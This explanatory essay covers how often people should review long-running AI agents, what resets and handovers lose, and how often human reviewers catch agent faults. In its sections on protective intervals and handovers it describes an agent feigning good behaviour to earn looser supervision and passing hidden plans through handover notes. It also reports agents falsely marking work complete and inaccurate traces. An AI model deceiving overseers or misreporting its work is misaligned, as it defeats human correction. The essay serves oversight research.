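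Suppose two steps remain, the agent gets each one right 85 percent of the time, and it takes one minute to confirm a result, inspect a step or redo a step. The time for corrections can be ignored, since somebody has to correct every error however often the work is checked. Checks and repairs take 3.1 minutes on average if a person checks after each step, and 2.4 minutes if they check only once, after both. Skipping the first check occasionally means redoing two steps instead of one, but it usually saves a minute.

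Unlike the square-root formula, this method can handle steps that differ in reliability. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a 16-step task less reliable than the others, the program placed more checks there. When they varied the reliability of all the steps together, it placed a check after nearly every step at 70 percent and a single check at the end at 99 percent. With the same times for confirming and redoing, the square-root formula gives a check about every 14 steps at 99 percent, so the two methods nearly agree at that level.

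In simulations where checks were placed at random, the results depended mainly on the number of checks, and the optimal schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. An operator who wants to review at unpredictable times would therefore probably lose little by doing so.

### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then tested the timetable on 48 people. Each participant did each of three kinds of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The agents were simulations with fixed speeds and planned errors, and the error was in the same place both times, so the two conditions differed only in when people checked. One agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, another edited a picture in 12, and a third cooked a meal in the video game Overcooked in 16. To set the timetables, the researchers assumed that the agents got between 87.5 and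 93 percent of steps right.

With checkpoints, average time fell 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming results, but 17 percent less on diagnosis and 22 percent less on waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation was 38 percent faster because there was less to look at. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the checkpoints, and 7 preferred to check only at the end.

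How much time checkpoints saved depended almost entirely on when the error occurred. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo with or without checkpoints.

The overall saving is probably too high for an average run, because every one of the paired trials contained an error. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would contain none, and checkpoints in those runs would only have taken time. Runs with several errors would raise the average saving. But an agent as reliable as the one in the migration would complete most 16-step tasks without an error, and checkpoints inside them would usually waste time. The model also assumes that people recognise every error they look at, although participants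 in the first study missed the error in 5 of 40 trials.

### Early checks or even spacing

If an engineer has time for only a few reviews, the results for early errors suggest doing them near the start. Luo and Ding reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026). They assumed that the agent gradually drifts away from what the person wants, and that each review covers the whole draft so far, so later reviews take more work. The gaps between reviews should then stay the same or grow as the task proceeds. If all reviews take the same amount of work, the gaps should be nearly equal.

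Two experiments tested this with language models as the agent, the person and the judge. In the clearer of the two, an agent built ten web pages, each in ten stages with three reviews. The judge gave an average of 7.7 out of 10 when the reviews came after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 7.6 when they came after stages 2, 5 and 8, a difference well within the margin of error. Pages reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9 averaged only 6.6, although those reviews involved the most reading. Pages reviewed after each of the first three stages averaged 6.2, and pages without any review averaged 4.4. In the other experiment, agents wrote literature reviews, and the timing of the checks made hardly any difference to quality, though early checks again involved much less reading.

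The engineer in the migration reads mostly new scripts at each checkpoint, so each review takes a similar amount of work and roughly even spacing makes sense. The first review should still come early, because the faults that Wang and colleagues traced tended to begin early, often in the plan.

### Efficient and protective spacing

All these calculations are for finding an efficient interval, the one that minimizes the combined burden of accidents and reviews. A protective interval is instead the longest stretch for which operators are willing to leave an agent alone when it might be pursuing a plan they would reject. It depends on how much the agent could do before the next review, not on the fault rate. A more capable agent can do more in the same number of steps, so the safe span may shrink as systems improve, as Carlsmith warns.

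As agents make fewer mistakes, the efficient interval between checks grows, but the interval needed for protection stays the same or gets shorter. The table shows the overhead when each review takes two steps.

| Fault rate | Efficient interval | Overhead at that interval | Overhead with a limit of 28 steps | Overhead with a limit of 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28 steps | 14% | 14% | 35% |
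| 0.05% | 89 steps | 4.5% | 7.8% | 33% |
| 0.005% | 283 steps | 1.4% | 7.2% | 33% |

The loss of usefulness from a fixed limit barely falls as the agent improves, because reviews account for almost all of it. However, a larger share of the loss is then due to protection. Under the 6-step limit, the least reliable agent in the table loses 35 points, of which 14 would be lost anyway to deal with accidents and 21 are due to protection. With the most reliable agent, protection accounts for about 32 points. A protective limit can cause no extra loss when the agent is very unreliable. If one step in 20 went wrong, the efficient interval between reviews would be 9 steps, so a limit of 28 would change nothing.

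The extra cost cannot exceed C/L, so cheaper reviews are the most direct way to reduce it. Shorter intervals may have another drawback that the formula leaves out. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers can become less careful when approval requests come too often.

The two purposes also call for different responses to good behaviour. Most proposals relax supervision as an agent proves itself. *Cadence* (2026) describes a scheduler for coding agents that waits longer between inspections each time one leads only to light advice, up to a maximum, and returns to the shortest interval after serious misbehaviour. In the model of *Minimal Oversight* (2026), the minimum frequency of human review falls as agents become better and more stable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance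 to decide when to relax approval requirements.

Lengthening the interval as an agent builds a good record is sensible for accidents, because a long run of sound episodes is good evidence of a low fault rate. Such a run is much weaker evidence against a hidden plan, since an agent might behave well in order to earn longer intervals. A limit meant to guard against hidden plans therefore has to stay in force whatever the agent's record. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. An operator who wants both kinds of protection can work out an interval for each and use the shorter one.

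A survey of 86 deployed systems, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. If a review takes as much effort as two steps, checking every ten steps would be efficient for agents that get about one step in 25 wrong. But intervals are getting longer where people trust their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

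Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. This works well against visible mistakes but less well against a hidden plan, because nothing prompts the user to step in.

Inside the AI companies, selective review has largely replaced checks at fixed intervals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week and that people read about 50 of them. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

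## What is lost when work is cut up and handed on

The formulas for spacing reviews assign the same overhead to every stop, but an agent can also lose some of what it has learned about the task when it stops. It loses little if it is only paused, but a reset erases everything that is not in the handover. The loss is also smaller for tasks that divide into pieces a newcomer can pick up easily.

### What an agent knows halfway through

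Apart from what it learned in training, a language model can use only the text in its limited context window. By step 120 of the migration, the window holds the company's instructions, the scripts so far, the test results and the agent's own reasoning. Much of this no longer matters, but the agent will need some of it later and may not have saved it anywhere else. Perhaps it stored one date column as text because 3,000 old records give only a year, or gave up matching customers by email address because families share addresses. It may also have learned from a log file that the billing software locks its tables on the first of each month, which the instructions don't mention.

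An agent might write in its handover note that the dates and the customer matching are finished, and list the remaining fields. The note would be accurate, but a fresh instance could still convert the text column into proper dates, because that looks like an improvement, and damage 3,000 records. It could also waste time on email addresses again. A longer note would help, but the agent has to write it before it knows what the later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, gives this difficulty as one reason discarding context can lead to failures.

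Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, measured how much of its history an agent needs at each step. They collected 193 runs on 45 command-line tasks and asked another model, GPT-5.5, which earlier steps a given step depended on. As the history grew from about 5 steps to about 30, the number of earlier steps needed rose only from 1.4 to 3.0. A short handover could therefore contain everything the next step needs, but it has to serve all the remaining steps, and each may depend on different earlier steps.

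A pause avoids this problem as long as the history still fits in the context window. When the window fills up, the harness (the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context) often replaces the earlier history with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Developers call this compaction. It loses details much as a handover does, and it happens whether or not anyone is reviewing the work. An agent left alone for a week therefore loses details too, so a reset adds less loss than it would if the agent otherwise remembered everything. With a reset at a checkpoint, unlike compaction, the engineer can read the notes and add what is missing.

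Anthropic's hosted service also reduces the loss by keeping a complete log of each session outside the context window, where the agent can look up earlier events. A fresh instance could search the log to find out why a date column contains text, but only if it suspected there was a reason.

### What fresh instances get wrong

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A summary of the post, with the same title, lists the failures Anthropic saw. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Later instances saw that a lot of work had been done and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly, though this can happen without a handover.

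Shen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their 45 tasks, first alone and then in six kinds of team, where each agent has its own context and learns about the others' work through messages. In the first two steps after an agent received a job, its tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often as they did later. The teams also went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, and nearly all of those steps repeated something an agent had already tried, as one would expect if messages leave out the dead ends. Between 4 and 30 percent of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, and the share was highest in the systems that compressed messages the most.

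If faults in the migration followed the same pattern, with 2.3 times the usual rate in the first two steps after each reset, the average fault rate would rise by about 11 percent in 24-step episodes and about 43 percent in 6-step episodes. These estimates are probably too high, because a failed tool call is often harmless (the agent sees the error message and tries again) and because an agent that receives a job from a teammate may know less than one that receives a careful handover.

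The time spent relearning may matter more. Suppose each fresh instance needs six steps to recover what its predecessor knew, and a review still takes the equivalent of two. Each stop then takes eight steps instead of two. By the square-root formula, the best interval doubles from 28 steps to 57, and the overhead doubles from 14 to 28 percent. If episodes are limited to 6 steps for protection, the overhead would be about 135 percent with resets, compared with 35 percent with pauses. An operator who wants very short episodes therefore has a strong reason to prefer pauses, unless the fresh start has benefits of its own.

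### When forgetting helps

Fresh starts have benefits, as Zhao's halfway restarts showed for arithmetic. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a wider range of work. The study split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and querying databases, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once.

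The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and kept relying on those guesses after the missing information arrived. The decline was mostly in reliability. The best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues then repeated all the pieces in a final message and gave the model one last attempt. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks.

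| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and fourth rows come close to comparing a reset with a pause. In both, the model's last message contains all the information, but in the fourth row the earlier conversation, including any wrong answers, is still in the window. Starting with a clean window raised the smaller model's score by about 18 points and the larger model's by about 14. A reset can therefore be much better than a pause when the handover is complete and the earlier work contains mistakes.

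In another test with the same two models, reliability fell sharply even when the instruction came in only two pieces. Context length therefore doesn't fully explain the drop, and a short episode can fail in the same way.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the loss to the simulated users, who never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the input to make the user's intention clear recovered much of the lost performance. An engineer at a checkpoint can clarify the intention for the agent. For small errors, an explicit correction may be enough. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it's probably better to give a fresh instance the full, corrected instructions than to add another message to the old conversation. These experiments used short chats and models now well behind the best, so the size of the effect in long runs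 with current models is uncertain.

### A benefit that faded

In March 2026, Anthropic described several months of experiments with harnesses for building complete applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because the agent still didn't start afresh. Resets with a structured handover fixed it, but added complexity, delay and extra tokens.

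Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, largely lacked the habit, so the developer removed the resets and ran the agent in one continuous session with compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". With the next model, Opus 4.6, the developer also stopped dividing the work into one-feature sprints and moved the AI evaluator from the end of every sprint to the end of the run. The evaluator was still useful for the parts of a build that the model could barely manage alone, but it had become unnecessary overhead on easier parts.

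This is one developer's account of a small number of builds, without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that resets can reduce usefulness more as models improve. An operator who imposed resets on Sonnet 4.5 for safety would also have got more useful work from it. With Opus 4.5, resets added complexity and delay and no longer solved a problem. Operators should therefore test pauses against resets again with each new model.

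### A puzzle in a million pieces

Some tasks divide so cleanly that a fresh instance can take over after every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution almost always failed with more than about six disks.

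Meyerson and colleagues' system handles each move as follows:

1. A fresh instance receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any answer that is unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. Further instances answer the same question independently, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
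4. The winning position goes to the next instance.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, completed the whole puzzle this way without a single error. The voting explains how. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, k the lead that an answer needs, and s the number of steps. If errors are independent and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then

chance of completing all s steps = (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

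If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and there is no voting, the chance of completing a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes at each move raises that chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 percent.

The puzzle is close to ideal for this method. Every instance receives a working strategy, so none has to find one. The position of the disks contains everything the next instance needs, so the handover loses nothing. Each step has one right answer, which lets the system count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle partly for these reasons, since they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan rather than find one. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve it.

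Most of this fails in the migration. Two correct scripts rarely match word for word, so another model or a test would have to judge whether they do the same thing. The voters' errors would also need to be independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 of the puzzle's moves twice, no move went wrong both times, although one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. On METR's more realistic tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts usually succeed or fail together. If every instance misreads the date column in the same way, they will all vote for the mistake.

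Dividing a task into single steps also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. An instance that sees only the current position cannot tell that an earlier instance passed on a wrong one. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one-step division on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, aims to break what it calls a "no-recovery bottleneck".

Meyerson and colleagues argue for the smallest possible pieces because a vote on a longer piece counts only if every step in it is right. By their formula, using pieces of m steps multiplies the cost by 1 ÷ pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a step is right. But the increase is large only when pieces are long compared with the gap between errors. With one error in 1,000 steps, 24-step pieces add about 2 percent to the cost, while 10,000-step pieces multiply it by about 22,000. Episodes of a few dozen steps would keep most of the benefit of small pieces and let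 each instance see enough of the work to notice that something is wrong.

The method also assumes that somebody has already divided the task. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents propose and vote on the division themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or would take too much computing to divide.

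### Parallel work and serial work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget. In some of the four team designs, a coordinating agent assigned the work. In others, the agents talked to one another directly or worked in isolation. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's average score, and each range runs from the worst team design to the best.

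| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through these sources in turn and explored each one less deeply. In Minecraft, crafting a stone wall takes only three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe, one the inventory and one the crafting, although the first two jobs were unnecessary and all the agents could already see the inventory. Their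 messages to each other used up computing they needed for planning.

The finance and crafting tasks differ in how much each step depends on the one before. Difficulty does not explain the contrast, since Kim and colleagues gave the two sets almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for crafting.

Even where coordination helped, the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks. That threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains less than 40 percent of the variation in new cases. If it holds, adding agents will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

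These results probably overstate how much a reset hurts performance. The agents in a team share one computing budget and often work at the same time, whereas episodes follow one another and each instance can have a full budget. The results are a better guide to which kinds of task are affected than to the size of the effect. None of the experiments included a person. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far derived such principles without a user, and argues that designers of multi-agent systems for users have to show that the extra agents are worthwhile.

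### Programmers in ten-minute turns

The closest human equivalent of a chain of resets is an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking. Ought (2018) built an app called Relay that lets people take turns on one problem. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers used it to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) reports that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

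The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for a single programmer. But the work was spread unevenly, and 15 of the problems were worked on by five or fewer people. Because Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison and players might improve with practice, they conclude only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

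The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress, but a bug in one line of the code remained when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. In another chain, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

One participant later described receiving a ten-page document that took the whole turn to read and had no clear next step. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had defined a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began marking which notes newcomers could skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

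Adding more notes can also make a handover worse. Goldhaber mentions an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When they also passed on their theories of how it worked, the next person could do worse, possibly because the theory discouraged experimenting. A fresh instance may likewise accept its predecessor's mistaken explanation for the duplicate customer numbers. Separating what the agent has tested from what it only believes would help.

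A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so the loss from reading should be much smaller for AI. The 41-player bug is more worrying, because an instance that receives working code and a list of next steps has little reason to check old lines, however fast it reads. The engineer therefore has reason to test the whole database at each checkpoint, not only the newest scripts.

### Microtasks and fixed plans

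Dividing the work went much better in an experiment with simpler tasks. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues gave each of 110 people one of three tasks: adding up a receipt, sorting seven lines of text or transcribing half a minute of speech. Each person did the task both as a whole and as a series of small pieces. In the divided version of the receipt task, people saw one item at a time and added it to a running total.

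The work took longer overall when it was split into pieces. Adding up a receipt took about 42 seconds more because people had to type many extra numbers. But people made fewer errors in all three kinds of work, and 77 percent found the pieces easier. Transcription was not significantly slower, probably because people given the whole recording already paused it every few seconds. Some evidence also suggested that interruptions slowed down the whole tasks but not the small ones.

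In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the same person completed all the pieces of a task, so it is evidence more about pauses than resets. The running total, like the position of the disks in the Hanoi puzzle, also contains everything needed for the next piece. The researchers chose tasks that divide easily, and they caution that many complex tasks have no obvious structure for dividing them.

The order of tasks can matter as well. *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) found that people finished simple writing tasks faster when the previous one was of the same type. If this also holds for agents, the agent should convert similar tables in one episode of the migration and deal with the billing queries in the next.

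For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine followed 22 online workers in six teams, each building a web application through a fixed sequence of tasks. The sequence helped the workers coordinate, but it often prevented them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers argue that complex work always needs such changes, so a better sequence would not solve the problem. These were case studies without a comparison group, and AI agents may adapt to a poor plan differently from people who are paid to complete assigned tasks.

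The danger with short episodes is that an engineer approves a plan at the first checkpoint and then judges all later work against it. If the agent discovers at step 90 that the old database has two incompatible kinds of customer account, it should be able to propose a different plan at the next checkpoint. Otherwise it cannot use what it has learned, even if pausing preserves everything it knows.

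Anthropic's harness had a partial solution. Its planning agent set out what the application should do but left the technical details open, because an early mistake in them would have spread to everything built on them. Before each sprint, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that tested it agreed on criteria for finished work. One part of a video game editor had 27 criteria. The finished game worked, while the game a single agent built from the same prompt did not respond to the controls. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much and had a planner and a tester, so nobody can tell how much dividing the work contributed.

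### Where to make the cuts

A checkpoint does the least harm when the agent can write down the complete state of the work. In the migration, that might be after it has converted one group of tables and the tests have passed. Moving a checkpoint to such a point adds little overhead, because the total overhead changes only slowly with the interval between checkpoints. If a protective limit runs out while the agent is still investigating why customer numbers appear twice, a pause is much safer than a reset.

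When a reset is necessary, the handover should contain the original instructions, the acceptance conditions for the finished work, the reasons for unusual choices and a list of failed attempts. Shen and colleagues built a system that keeps the instructions and acceptance conditions in every agent's context and passes results only to the agents that depend on them. It outperformed the other systems they tested, but it also had extra checks, so the improved handovers may not explain all of the difference. But a detailed handover in free text makes it easier for a system to pass on a hidden plan.

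The table gives rough estimates, based on these experiments, of how much useful work an operator should expect to lose. The estimates exclude the reviewer's time and assume a competent handover.

| Type of task | Example | Loss with pauses | Loss with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pieces | Converting separate batches of records with a tested script | Very small | Very small |
| Known method, and a short record contains the whole state | Towers of Hanoi, adding up a receipt | Very small | Very small, or a gain |
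| Separate lines of research that someone combines at the end | Analysing a company's filings, news and operations | Small | Small if the pieces match the lines of research |
| Dependent steps with good tests and written records | Building software one feature at a time | Small | Moderate, but a gain with models that handle long contexts badly |
| Dependent steps with constraints that appear along the way | Debugging, matching fields between two old databases | Small | Large |
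| Work whose parts emerge only in the doing | Designing a new product, planning a research project | Small if the plan can change, otherwise moderate | Large |

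## What human reviewers catch

The calculations so far assume that the engineer catches 70 percent of faulty episodes. Experiments with people checking agents' work suggest that this figure is too high. In the experiment most similar to the migration, reviewers fixed 39 percent of the hidden faults. At that rate, ten checkpoints would raise the migration's chance of success from 30 percent to about 47 percent, instead of 69 percent.

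### Four jobs at a checkpoint

The engineer first has to review what the company asked for, what the agent had done by the last checkpoint, and which problems were still open. Next, they read and test the new migration scripts. They also have to judge whether the work is still heading toward the database the company wants. Then they decide whether to let the agent continue, send it back with a correction, change the instructions, or stop the project.

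Short episodes make the output easier to judge because there is less of it, as Zhou and colleagues found. They have a mixed effect on how easily reviewers keep track of context. An engineer who looked at a migration this morning remembers more than one who last saw it a week ago, but has to refamiliarize themselves with it more often.

Reviewers have more trouble judging from a short episode whether the work is heading in the right direction, because most of the task is out of sight. Wang and colleagues found a typical gap between a fault and the visible failure that would span six or seven checkpoints in the migration. In 32 of their 95 failed runs, evidence against the error already existed when the agent made it. In another 36, the evidence appeared only later, so a reviewer might have had to connect it with work from an earlier episode. By Claude's assessment, a clear statement of the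 task and its limits, fixed before the start, would have caught the fault in 67 percent of runs. The engineer should therefore compare each episode with the original instructions, not only with the previous handover.

### Silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent. Before they could finish a task, the code had to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the other two it contained a silent defect, one that the checks did not detect.

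Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

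Hardly anyone skipped the review. Participants most often failed because they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the error but misread the result.

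Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. To judge a review, a company would do better to ask the engineer what they tested than how confident they are.

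More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain part of the gain. Still, telling reviewers about faults that surface after they have approved the work seems worthwhile, and many companies could do it at little expense.

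The 39 percent figure is a rough guide to how reviewers perform in general. The researchers planted the defects, and participants fixed 8 percent of them in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in a serious one. An engineer responsible for real customer records has more reason to be careful, but also has to check longer scripts that depend on each other.

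### What people miss in an agent's record

Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) bear on whether reviewers do better with a full account of what the agent did. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a trace, a step-by-step record of its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

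In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the trace's report that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart contained two. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

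The second study added shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52 percent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain part of the difference.

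When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Wang and colleagues found that the log often contains evidence of the fault. But a reviewer who reads the log straight through may approve a sensible method without noticing that one step failed. It is probably safer to start from the requirements and use the log to look up how the agent met each one.

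For the third study, the researchers built an interface along these lines, which linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the trace. Participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
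| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts of wrong answers caught, derived from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new interface, participants found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this, since the agent's record of what it had completed could be wrong. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

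People also changed what they counted as a correct result while the agent worked. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Others added requirements after seeing what the agent had found. A checkpoint lets people make these changes before the agent finishes, which is useful even when there is no error to catch.

### Approval as a habit

Psychologists studied this kind of supervision long before language models. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later researchers described automation complacency, where people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable, and automation bias, where people accept a system's recommendation instead of looking for other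 information.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent and described users who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are harmless.

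Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's newer post. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since most testers approved the command even near the start. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such approvals with an automated check. Even so, a real engineer would have to refuse about five times as often as these testers to reach 70 percent.

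People respond differently to a plan than to a single command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. The comparison is loose, because a single command is usually fine, while a user may reject a plan over a matter of taste. But a plan shows where the work is going, and people evidently have opinions about that, so it makes sense for the agent to present its next plan along with the finished work at every checkpoint.

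Anthropic's study of agents in use found that as people gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks.

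### More checkpoints, less attention

Suppose the engineer has four hours in total to review the migration and needs ten minutes at each checkpoint to recover the context. With ten checkpoints, 140 minutes remain for inspecting 240 steps, or 35 seconds per step. With 20 checkpoints, 40 minutes remain, or ten seconds per step. With 24 checkpoints, recovering the context takes all four hours, leaving no time to inspect the steps.

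This matters because adding checkpoints does little for the result if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. When faults are rare within an episode, the earlier formula simplifies to

chance of success ≈ e^(−nf(1 − c))

where n is the number of steps, f the fault rate and c the share of faulty episodes that the reviewer catches. The review interval has dropped out. If going from ten checkpoints to 20 reduced c from 70 to 60 percent, the chance of success would fall from 69 to about 61 percent. If the engineer approved every step separately and caught faults as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 240 approvals would give about a 35 percent chance, compared with 30 percent for no review at all.

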